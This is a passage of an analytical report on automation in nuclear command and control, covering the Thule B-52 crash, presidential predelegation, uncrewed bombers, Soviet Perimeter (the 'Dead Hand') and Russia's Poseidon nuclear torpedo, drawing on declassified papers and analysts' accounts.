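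Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* gave the always/never dilemma its best-known treatment, considered what would have happened if the empty aircraft had hit the radar. The air defence headquarters would have lost the radar and the bomber watching it at the same moment, with no sign of a nuclear explosion. A surprise attack on Thule with conventional weapons would have looked the same. The only other source of news would have been an undersea telephone cable, which was unreliable. (Thule did not get a satellite link until 1974.)

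The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan's book where accounts differ, describes a worse case. Thule also had a "bomb alarm", a sensor that reported the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast could destroy it. The bombs of the time might have produced a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off by accident. A nuclear explosion near the base would have turned the bomb alarm red and silenced both the radar station and the B-52. The cabin fire would then have given headquarters three indications of a successful nuclear attack.

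The officials in Washington responsible for deciding whether an accident could explain the evidence did not know that a bomber was near Thule, so they would have struggled to guess the true cause. The map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight there, and Strategic Air Command had decided that civilian officials did not need to know about the mission.

Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* argues that extra safety devices in a complex organisation often produce hidden "common-mode failures", in which one fault defeats several safeguards together. The bomber at Thule was one of these extra safety devices. It helped in 1961 by providing a check that did not depend on the telephone lines, but in 1968 it could have destroyed the radar it was there to check.

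How close this came to war is a matter of judgement. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion, which is some evidence that the worse case was unlikely. Air traffic controllers at Thule had known about the fire for 17 minutes and might have passed the news on. The other warning radars would have detected no missiles. And in 1961 Power had kept the bombers on the ground despite losing contact with everything at once. The most likely result in 1968 was therefore another alert, which would have been dangerous mainly if Soviet forces had noticed it and responded with their own.

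Sagan's scenario is more troubling if software, rather than a general, decides whether to launch. It would have met every condition of a program set to launch on a flash, a silent radar and a silent patrol. The flash sensor was also too unreliable to confirm a nuclear explosion. When a power cut blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, the bomb alarms there should have turned yellow to show that they were out of contact. Two alarms in different cities turned red because of wiring errors, which was consistent with a blackout caused by nuclear explosions. The command centre of the federal emergency planning office went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

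The crash also caused a political crisis in Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons there. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025), it exposed contradictions in Danish policy. In a statement reproduced by the State Department, the Danish foreign minister said his government assumed no American aircraft carried nuclear weapons over Greenland. But by Kristensen's count, four to eight nuclear bombs had been in Greenland's airspace at any given time for almost a decade. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been diverted to Thule in an emergency, and this false account became the official one.

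Strategic Air Command took the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert flights the day after the crash. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had tried to end the flights in 1966. He argued that the warning radars now worked, that missiles had made the airborne bombers redundant and that ending the flights would save $123 million a year. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. The episode partly supports Horowitz and colleagues' claim that states accept risky arrangements when they fear losing the ability to retaliate, since the flights began out of fear for the bombers on the ground. But they continued after much of that reason had gone, because Strategic Air Command wanted to keep them.

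### Who could order a strike if the president could not

Positive control works only if someone is alive and in contact to send the order, so Eisenhower turned to predelegation. Declassified papers, some of which Burr (2001) published, show the limits he set. A draft from February 1957, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, confined commanders to the "necessary" weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president at once. Eisenhower's guidelines of May 1957 became the basis for the fuller instructions he approved in late 1959.

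The 1959 instructions went to commanders who included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in the Atlantic and in Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the most likely case planners foresaw was a nuclear first strike after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Defense Department.

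The relevant passage of the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applies when a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors removed the words that follow, which presumably gave the authority to retaliate. A commander who had only lost contact would not have met these conditions. Power, who received this memorandum, was close to that position in November 1961, when the lines were dead and no attack had been confirmed.

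A designer could write the same two conditions into a bomber's software, which would be safer than a rule that relied on silence alone. But the first condition, confirming an attack, is the hard part, and the method for doing so is not public. The State Department's parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* uses the same wording about authentication, and censors have blanked out its entire section on operational limits. Whatever the procedure was, a headquarters with many sources of information could carry it out more easily than a lone aircraft over the Arctic.

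A general might order a retaliatory strike without the president, but a B-52 crew still needed the general's order. Air defence was the exception. On 26 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down, and American F-102A fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, any of the F-102A pilots could have fired these missiles at his own discretion. These piloted fighters are the nearest American equivalent to a single platform that could use nuclear weapons by itself.

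Other fighter pilots had believed the night before that a world war had begun. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis. They were starting down the runway when someone raced out from the command centre in a car and signalled them to stop.

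These arrangements remained secret for almost 40 years. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced the first official papers to confirm them, and the government released Eisenhower's instructions only in April 2001. The papers suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of the arrangements still existed, which is hard to reconcile with Knight-Boyle's report that the last formal case ended in 1992.

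### Longer patrols without a crew

An uncrewed bomber could do the job of the old airborne alert with longer flights than a crewed one. Horowitz and colleagues note that pilots of the B-2, the American stealth bomber, have flown for at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80. With refuelling in the air, an uncrewed bomber could stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. Keeping 12 bombers in the air takes 288 flying hours a day, which means about seven take-offs a day with 40-hour missions and fewer than four with 80-hour missions.

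The figures somewhat overstate the uncrewed bomber's advantage in endurance. The aircraft that stayed up for 80 hours was Orion, a propeller-driven surveillance drone that did not have to carry hydrogen bombs or evade modern air defences. Horowitz and colleagues also cite a record of 64 days for an aircraft refuelled in flight, but that was a Cessna 172 in 1958, with people aboard. It shows that an engine can run for two months and that a crew can endure longer flights than the B-2's record suggests, at least when they are not under fire.

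The main benefit would be survivability, because an enemy planning a first strike can aim at an airfield but would have to find and shoot down bombers already in flight. Patrols near their targets could also strike sooner after an order. Horowitz and colleagues add that a state could keep armed bombers on long patrols during a crisis to signal that it was serious. A poorer nuclear state might see uncrewed aircraft as a cheap, long-range substitute for a bomber force, though cheap aircraft would probably be easier to shoot down.

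Signalling and survivability conflict because the enemy has to see a bomber for it to send a signal, but a bomber survives best unseen. A patrol close enough to strike quickly can also look like the start of an attack. The stray B-52 of August 1962 caused concern from 300 miles away.

Endurance also affects how dangerous it would be to let a bomber launch its weapons by itself. A British submarine captain can reportedly spend days checking whether the country still exists. A bomber has to land before its fuel runs out, and in a nuclear war its tankers and airfields may be gone. Its software would therefore have a deadline that a submarine's would not, and might have to either fire on weak evidence or lose the weapons. An aircraft that could stay up for 80 hours rather than 40 would have twice as long to wait for better evidence, which would make autonomous launch less dangerous in this respect.

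Leaving out the crew would remove some hazards. The Thule fire, for example, began when the crew turned up the heat and cushions they had brought aboard ignited. Other hazards would remain, such as refueling in the air, which uncrewed bombers would have to do repeatedly on patrols of several days. In 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and one of its hydrogen bombs lay in the Mediterranean for 80 days before the US Navy recovered it.

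### Nobody aboard to take control

The bomber at Thule flew its last minutes with four hydrogen bombs and no crew aboard, and in that time it turned around and flew back. An uncrewed fleet would carry its weapons with nobody aboard from take-off. Horowitz and colleagues object mainly that no person would have physical control of the weapons. A crew can ignore a suspicious message, pull a circuit breaker, or notice that the aircraft is going the wrong way.

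Software can fail in ways its makers never thought to test. In 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation, part of their fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. An uncrewed bomber with the same fault might be unable to contact headquarters, determine its position or follow another aircraft by eye. Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow uses. They contrast the space shuttle, whose engineers nearly eliminated errors from about 500,000 lines of code, with the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines.

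An aircraft programmed to fly home when its link fails still has to navigate there correctly. In 2011, Iran obtained a secret American drone, the RQ-170. Iran claimed to have taken it over electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. If the aircraft had been a bomber carrying nuclear weapons, Iran would have obtained those too.

Cutting the radio link would not make the bomber safe from hackers, who could still tamper with the aircraft on the ground or hide malicious code in the software that technicians use for maintenance. In the worst case, which Horowitz and colleagues think less likely, a third party could use a hijacked bomber to start a war between two other countries, which is known as catalytic escalation.

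An uncrewed bomber that turned back when its link failed would still be under positive control, and its faults would mostly lead to crashes and lost weapons. But such a bomber depends on its link much more than a B-52 did, because it may need the link to fly and fight as well as to receive orders. An enemy with good jammers could therefore make the entire patrol turn back. A state that had built its retaliation around these aircraft would then have a strong reason to change the rule that they turn back when they lose the link, and could do so by altering the software.

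### What air forces have said about it

The B-21 Raider, a new American stealth bomber, can carry nuclear weapons and is reportedly "optionally manned", meaning that it could fly with or without a crew. The US Air Force has been reluctant to use uncrewed aircraft for nuclear missions. *RPA Vector*, its 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, stated that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that the air force might not consider uncrewed aircraft for it even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said the B-21 was planned to have a crew. "I like the man in the loop," he said, particularly for nuclear missions.

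Horowitz and colleagues concluded from these statements that an uncrewed nuclear B-21 was very unlikely, but the evidence is fairly thin. Both statements predate the aircraft's first flight in November 2023, and neither forbids an uncrewed nuclear version. The 2013 plan leaves the question open if engineers can develop the safeguards, and a later general may be more receptive to the idea than Rand was.

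Distrust of uncrewed aircraft may outlast any particular policy. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald, whose work Horowitz and colleagues cite, surveyed the American controllers who call in air strikes near friendly troops. The controllers tended to prefer crewed aircraft, saying that a pilot had "skin in the game", although there was no evidence that crewed aircraft did the job better. Other military personnel dispute the finding and say that troops are learning to trust drones. If the preference is real, it would probably be stronger for nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be far worse and nobody could build trust through experience.

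Russia has sounded more open to the idea. In 2012 a lieutenant general in its air force said that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The general did not suggest that the bomber would choose for itself when to attack.

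## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership

Soviet planners feared that an American attack could kill their leaders before anyone gave the order to retaliate. In the 1970s they began work on a way to send the launch order after the leaders were dead, and by the mid-1980s they had Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand.

Most detailed accounts of Perimeter put officers at the last step, though they disagree about how much those officers had left to decide. Many popular accounts describe the system as working without people. *Russia has modernised the Perimeter system for a retaliatory nuclear strike* (Esina, 2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, calls it a system of automatic retaliation.

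### From the switch to the launch

Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected some of them for the Pentagon. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, drew on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. Taken together, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

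1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it is semi-dormant.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which would show up as light, seismic shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a line to the General Staff, the top military command.
4. If the line works, and 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that somebody is still alive to give orders.
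5. If the line is dead, authority to launch passes at once to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
6. If they use it, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The wait in the fourth step applies only while the line is working. Once there are explosions and no contact, the reported sequence doesn't require the officers to wait.

The first step, which Podvig (2026), an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, calls the preliminary command in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, matters most for safety. It opens the command system so that a launch order can pass through, and the leaders would normally give it only after their satellites or radars had detected an attack. Podvig adds that, strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the rockets and their radio links, one of several channels for sending an order. The Dead Hand is the wider arrangement that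 lets a command post act without the leaders.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. From a mock war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew into space and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo without any action by its crew and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two missiles, 40 minutes apart, but the test looked unremarkable.

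Perimeter bypassed the missile crews, which removed many of the people who might have refused to launch. It could leave most of the Soviet arsenal under the control of three or four officers, about as many as it takes to fire the missiles of one British submarine.

### Whether a person had to turn the key

The witnesses disagree about how much of the sequence was automatic, and about whether the Soviet Union ever built a version with no people in it. The blog post *dead hand revealed* (2010) summarises an interview with another witness, Vitalii Kataev, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes a further one, Andrian Danilevich. The journalist David Hoffman gave his account in an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009).

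| Witness | What sends the launch order | Fully automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces (1992) | Sensors, with no need for a button | In place, but off except in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev, Communist Party adviser on defence industry | The leaders, or sensors once the leaders have lifted a block | Part of the system he described |
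| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff adviser | Unclear | Explored, then dropped as "too dangerous and unreliable" |
| Viktor Surikov, missile engineer (1993) | Sensors, in his own design | Designed, but "never realized" |
| Valery Yarynich, as reported by Thompson (2009) | Officers in a bunker | Described a system with officers |
| Bruce Blair (1993) | A small team, with everything else automated | Nearly |
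| David Hoffman (2009) | Three or four officers with a checklist | Planned, then dropped as too risky |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other most directly. In December 1992, as Hines and Mishulovich recorded, Korobushin told Hines that a system was in place which would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. Nine months later, Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two of his superiors had approved it. By his account, Korobushin then persuaded Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, whom he advised, to reject it. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had told Hines that a system he had helped to block was in operation.

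Surikov is more believable than Korobushin, since an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin was answering a question about PD-59, an American directive that reportedly envisaged striking the Soviet leadership early in a war, and he wanted to show that it "would have been futile".

A document from the time also supports Surikov. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's military industry department, complained in an internal paper that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" was getting too little attention. *dr strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reproduces the passage. Belyakov was senior enough to know if the country already had such a system, and he is unlikely to have asked for one if it did. Kataev seems to have worked in the same department, so the automatic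 trigger he described seems unlikely to have been working by then.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Russian arsenal, describes an early version of Perimeter that the supreme commander could have activated at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then have launched by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners dropped this version because they feared that the stop order might not get through. In the version they kept, a command centre could act without the leaders only if the supreme commander had authorised it beforehand, contact with the commander had been lost, and sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

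Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote instead that an automatic mode had existed in the 1980s, but that Soviet forces were not operating the system that way when Belyakov wrote. Most likely, Soviet engineers designed full automation and may have had some of the equipment for it, while the military kept people at the last step. This is some evidence against the idea that frightened states will automate whatever they can, because Soviet commanders feared a first strike and had a worked-out design for automatic retaliation, but apparently turned it down.

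It is unclear how much human judgment the officers added. In Hoffman's account, they sat in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow and checked whether the switch was on, whether contact with the leadership was lost, and whether there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they could launch. Thompson points out that such an officer would be alone with evidence that everyone he knew was dead, and that soldiers learn to follow checklists. Asked whether he would have launched, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an officer turns a key when a red light comes on or the signal goes straight to the lock.

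Podvig's objection is fair if the officers have no information beyond the red light. But people sometimes reject an instruction because it makes no sense. Podvig cites a case from a book by Yarynich in which the rocket forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division carried out the procedures and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error. Presumably they could compare the message with the peacetime conditions around them, which officers in a sealed bunker after several explosions could not do.

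### Why sure retaliation might let leaders wait

The former officers say that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. Korobushin said a Soviet leader would have had little time to decide. Satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but the military did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had tracked them, about 14 minutes before the first impact. Firing on a false warning would start a nuclear war, but a leader who waited during a real attack might be killed before giving the order.

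Perimeter gave the leader a third choice, which was to switch it on and wait. Retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leader was dead, but if the warning was false, nothing would explode and the leader could switch the system off again. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, as saying that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

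An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a leader thinks that failing to retaliate would be exactly as bad as starting a war by mistake, and that waiting through a real attack would rule out any retaliation. This leader should fire as soon as the warning seems more likely to be true than false. If Perimeter would deliver the retaliation in nine cases out of ten, waiting through a real attack becomes a tenth as bad, and the leader should hold fire until about 91% sure the attack is real. A leader who was 70% sure would therefore wait if Perimeter existed but fire if it didn't. Other numbers would give different thresholds, but Perimeter would still raise the certainty needed to fire for any leader who cares about both mistakes.

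The best argument for delegation is that it gives leaders a reason not to rush a launch, which could prevent accidental wars as well as strengthen deterrence. Britain's letters of last resort give a prime minister much the same reason to wait, without relying on a machine.

Perimeter could give leaders a reason to wait only if the missiles could survive an attack, because it protects the order to launch but not the missiles themselves. Soviet officials disagreed about how many would have been left. Podvig writes that from the early 1970s the main plan was to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Surikov told Hines that truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could do this, so the basic plan was to strike first if an attack seemed to be coming. Korobushin said that all the planning he knew of assumed launching while the American missiles were still in flight. If either Surikov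 or Korobushin was right, leaders would have had strong reasons to fire early with or without Perimeter. No public record shows a Soviet leader holding back because of the system.

The leaders would also have to switch Perimeter on before they were killed. That decision is easier than launching because it can be reversed, but a surprise attack could still come too quickly for them to make it. Cautious leaders would therefore want the system on early in a crisis, and might leave it on for a long time.

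### A new way to start a war by accident

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was not on and that the leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Kataev, who was also there, said his department had regarded the whole of the early 1980s as a crisis, a "pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night. Perimeter was probably not in service for most of those years. But keeping the system off until a crisis is a weaker safeguard if leaders can believe for several years that they are in one. Staff can also switch it on by accident, as the mistaken preliminary command shows.

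Once the system is on, a single nuclear explosion near Moscow could satisfy both remaining conditions, because it would register on the sensors and might also destroy the lines to the General Staff. The explosion could come from an accident or from an attack by terrorists or a third country. The crash at Thule could have misled American headquarters in much the same way.

An enemy might also fire only a few weapons, hoping to keep the war small. If those weapons happened to cut off the leadership, the response would be far larger than the attack, since Blair describes Perimeter as built for "a massive salvo". Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, which is also when the leaders would have the system switched on.

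However, Perimeter's conditions require evidence of a nuclear explosion, which is much harder to mistake than a satellite warning. A country that launches on warning would fire before it had that evidence. If having Perimeter made leaders wait, it probably reduced the overall danger of accidental war, provided that it stayed off most of the time and its officers could refuse to launch. If leaders would have fired early anyway, it added another way for a war to start.

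### Why the secret weakened it

In a 1985 paper, Belyakov proposed switching on the automatic system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He had seen that the certainty of retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, a problem the film *Dr. Strangelove* made famous.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Soviet officials were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. He thought the more interesting reason was that they had built it partly to deter themselves, and the enemy did not need to know about it for that. But it could deter only Soviet leaders and commanders who knew it existed and trusted it.

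The secrecy seems to have worked. When American officials adopted PD-59 in 1980, several years before Perimeter was ready, they had no warning of a coming system that might make an attack on the Soviet leadership pointless. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Perimeter can therefore have done little to deter the United States during the Cold War, though it may have reassured leaders in Moscow. Later advocates of automatic retaliation, in the United States and North Korea, have made their case publicly.

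### What Russia has said about it since

In 1992 Korobushin said Russia had the system "right now". A year later Blair wrote that the Russians were spending lavishly to modernise it and kept it on alert at all times. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert.

The most recent evidence concerns a command post that the Russian military calls Object 1335, inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports on a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, based on more than two million Russian procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

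Danwatch concluded that Russia had reactivated the system. Podvig replied that it had never been switched off. According to a poster found by the Dossier Center, construction at the site began in 1982 and has continued since. Podvig accepts that the upgrade was large but sees no sign that it changed how Russia would order a strike. He also rejects the idea that it shows paranoia, because any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

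Russian state media gave conflicting accounts. On 27 September 2026, Esina repeated the finding that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Two days later, Ikodinović (2026) called the story of a reactivated system untrue in *A secret bunker, the "dead hand" and new Russian nuclear weapons*, an article for Sputnik's Serbian service. Neither article gives much detail about how the system works now.

Victor Khalin, a retired major-general, took part in the upgrade after 2005. According to Podvig, Khalin has written that the system can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In Russian military usage, an automated system helps people to act, while an automatic one acts without them. If Khalin is right, Russia could take the officers out of the last step. There is no public information on whether it has ever done so, even in an exercise, or on how many officers are on duty, what they may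 refuse to do, or what software now interprets the sensors.

Podvig is more worried about automation at an earlier stage. Computers already help to assess the warning data that leaders would use to decide whether to give the preliminary command, and a mistake in that assessment could prompt them to launch before anything had exploded.

### Less evidence at sea and in the air

Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for explosions. Its engineers could put sensors wherever they wanted, connect them by cable and test them in peacetime. A submarine in the Atlantic cannot measure air pressure or radiation in Moscow. It might detect a distant explosion through the water, and a bomber might detect a flash, but it would be hard to tell from either signal whether their own country had been hit.

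Lost contact is also weaker evidence of an attack for a submarine on patrol than for a command bunker with several lines to the General Staff. The leaders could switch Perimeter off when a crisis ended, but a submarine that had been ordered to arm its launch software might never receive the order cancelling it. Soviet planners gave up the automatic timer because of the same fault. Perimeter also left the last step to officers, and an uncrewed submarine would have none aboard.

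Perimeter also suggests how a state could retaliate after its leaders are killed without building submarines that can launch on their own. Podvig writes that later versions of the command rockets could send launch orders to submarines and bombers as well as to missiles on land. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was building underground command posts in the Urals, with hardened antennas for ordering deeply submerged submarines to retaliate. If the submarines are safe and only the leaders are vulnerable, a state can concentrate on making sure that a launch order arrives, and the submarines don't need to be able to launch without one.

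## Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, about 20 metres long and 2 metres across, that carries a nuclear warhead. A crewed submarine takes it to sea and fires it. People often call it a drone because it has no crew and could in principle run for a very long time. Russia's present leaders want it to make sure that a warhead would reach the United States even if American defences could shoot down Russia's missiles. Soviet engineers built Perimeter for a different purpose, to make sure that a launch order would reach the missiles.

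### Russian claims and outside estimates

Poseidon became public in November 2015, when Russian television filmed a page about it in a briefing book at a meeting between President Putin and defence officials. Analysts still debate whether the leak was deliberate. The boldest claims have come from Putin and from unnamed sources in Russian state media. Natalucci's *Russia completes testing of 'Poseidon' thermonuclear torpedo*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, includes some of these claims. More cautious estimates come from Lemmer's *Poseidon* (2022), a brief from the Hertie School in Berlin, and from H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst who works from satellite images, photographs and Russian forum posts. Sutton's main account is *Russian Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear-Powered Nuclear-Armed Autonomous Torpedo*, published on Covert Shores.

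| | Russian claims | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 107 knots | About 70 knots |
| Range | Intercontinental | From 10,000 km to practically unlimited |
| Depth | Unmatched in the world | About 1,000 metres |
| Yield | 100 megatons in early reports, later 2 | Probably 2 megatons |
| Waves | A tsunami that would destroy a coast | Far weaker than a natural tsunami |
| Interception | Impossible | Very hard with existing weapons |

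The claimed speed is almost certainly too high. Some torpedoes exceed 100 knots by travelling inside a gas bubble, but according to Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, this takes a rocket, and Poseidon has a propulsor that needs water to push against. Even 70 knots (130 km/h) is well above the 50 knots of an ordinary torpedo.

The 100-megaton figure seems to have begun as speculation in the Russian media. A 2-megaton yield would still be about 133 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As for the tsunami, an American government study that Lemmer cites found that a shallow-water explosion turns only about 5% of its energy into waves.

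Putin said in October 2025 that nobody could intercept Poseidon, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media (2025). Sutton agrees that it would outrun and outdive most existing weapons, but Covert Shores' *Killing KANYON* outlines defences that NATO could build, such as sensors and torpedo-firing mines that aircraft would drop across Poseidon's path. Sutton also doubts Putin's claim that the weapon is quiet.

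### Close to service, by Russia's account

On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said it was launched from a submarine and, for the first time, its reactor was started and drove it for a while. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) found no independent confirmation. The best hint was that six unidentified ships were off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia tests weapons, in an area civilian ships had little reason to visit.

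Four days after the claimed test, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed from the outset to carry Poseidon. It reportedly carries six. According to TWZ's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025), the Khabarovsk uses the hull design of Russia's newest missile submarines without the missile section. The Belgorod, an older submarine that the navy converted, has been in service since 2022. It also carries six Poseidons according to most accounts, or four according to one.

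On 26 July 2026 Putin told sailors in St Petersburg that Poseidon was in its final stage and would soon go on combat duty. The head of the navy said the same day that the fleet already had a carrier for it, as the Russian government's newspaper reported in *Putin's words about Poseidon became a warning to the West* (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). On 16 August the submarine Khabarovsk went to sea for the first time, according to the Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, which relied on Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced it. The Khabarovsk will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a base for Poseidon. Work on a sister ship, the Orenburg, began in 2025.

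Putin's remarks in July imply that Poseidon was not yet in service, although the state news agency TASS had reported in January 2023 that the first batch was ready. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026) finds no confirmation that a finished, deployable weapon exists, and adds that Russia cannot test the complete system, warhead included, without risking an environmental disaster. The carrier submarines exist, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the torpedo works.

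### What Poseidon does by itself

Poseidon has to steer itself to its target, apparently without satellites. Sutton suggests that not needing them may be one of its attractions, since Russia could lose its satellites early in a nuclear war. But Poseidon's ability to steer itself gives it no more control over whether nuclear weapons are used than a ballistic missile has.

An unnamed Russian defence source told state media that a "fully automated operating system" would take Poseidon past any anti-submarine barrier, and Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian article suggesting that it might use AI to do this. Sutton expects its route planning to be "simple (read reliable) and relatively direct", with speed and depth protecting it. Nobody outside the programme has examined the software, but Sutton's view is more plausible because a weapon that Russia can rarely test needs simple software that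 is unlikely to fail, and the defence source had a motive to exaggerate.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target. None of the Russian claims describe it deciding when to launch, either. The least clear case is its use against ships. In July 2018 the Russian defence ministry said that Poseidon would help the navy fight groups of warships led by aircraft carriers. Unlike a city, a carrier could sail hundreds of miles while the torpedo was on its way. Lemmer notes that Poseidon would need either to receive updates from Russia or to track the ships itself, perhaps by listening for them, and that both would be hard without revealing its position.

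A Poseidon that tracked ships by sound would have to distinguish a carrier from a large merchant ship, so its software would be selecting targets in a limited sense. An error could sink a neutral country's ships. But a person would already have decided to use a nuclear weapon, whereas autonomous launch would take that decision away from people.

### On patrol or on the seabed

Poseidon is a delivery vehicle if a crew fires it on orders at a chosen target. It would act as a launch platform if it went to sea and waited there before anyone had decided to attack. Lemmer leaves open whether Poseidon could roam the oceans for months until an order came. Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone* describes a scenario in which it loiters at depth during a crisis and then sprints to its target. A Poseidon that waited for a genuine order would still be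 under positive control. It would match Guest's scenario only if its software could begin the attack without an order, for example after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with Russia.

Covert Shores gives several reasons to think that Poseidon does not wait at sea. If it could roam, the navy could launch it from a pier and avoid paying for enormous submarines. A drone on a long patrol would also have little use for Poseidon's high speed. It would need a buoyancy system and small thrusters to manoeuvre slowly, but the drawing shown on television in 2015 seems to show no buoyancy system. The argument about cost is strong but not conclusive, because a submarine can also release the weapon much closer to its target. The drawing is more than ten years old, and the design may have changed.

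A seabed launcher would avoid the buoyancy problem, since the torpedo could lie still until someone fired it. Russia would also not have to rely on host submarines, which an enemy could follow and sink. Reports of such a launcher, usually called Skif, go back to May 2013, when a Russian television channel said that Skif could wait on the seabed and hit targets on land and at sea. In November 2017 Viktor Bondarev, a senator and former air force chief, reportedly said that Skif seabed missiles were in service.

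The evidence for the launcher is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Covert Shores concludes that the 2013 and 2017 reports both appear to concern ballistic missiles. The links between the name and Poseidon include a 2014 comment on a Russian forum and the filename of a photograph posted in 2015. Russia has two special-purpose ships that could lay and retrieve the weapon, but both are also useful for ordinary testing. Lemmer and Horowitz et al. also mention the launcher, but they cite Sutton, who mentions only "reports and rumors".

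A seabed launcher would need a secure link to receive its order to fire. A treaty that came into force in 1972 bars states from putting nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from their own coasts. Within that distance Russia could run a cable from the shore, so it would have little reason to let the launcher act alone. Further out, the cable would be longer and easier for an enemy to find and cut, so Russia would have more reason to build a launcher that could fire without an order. None of the reports that Sutton collected describes such a launcher.

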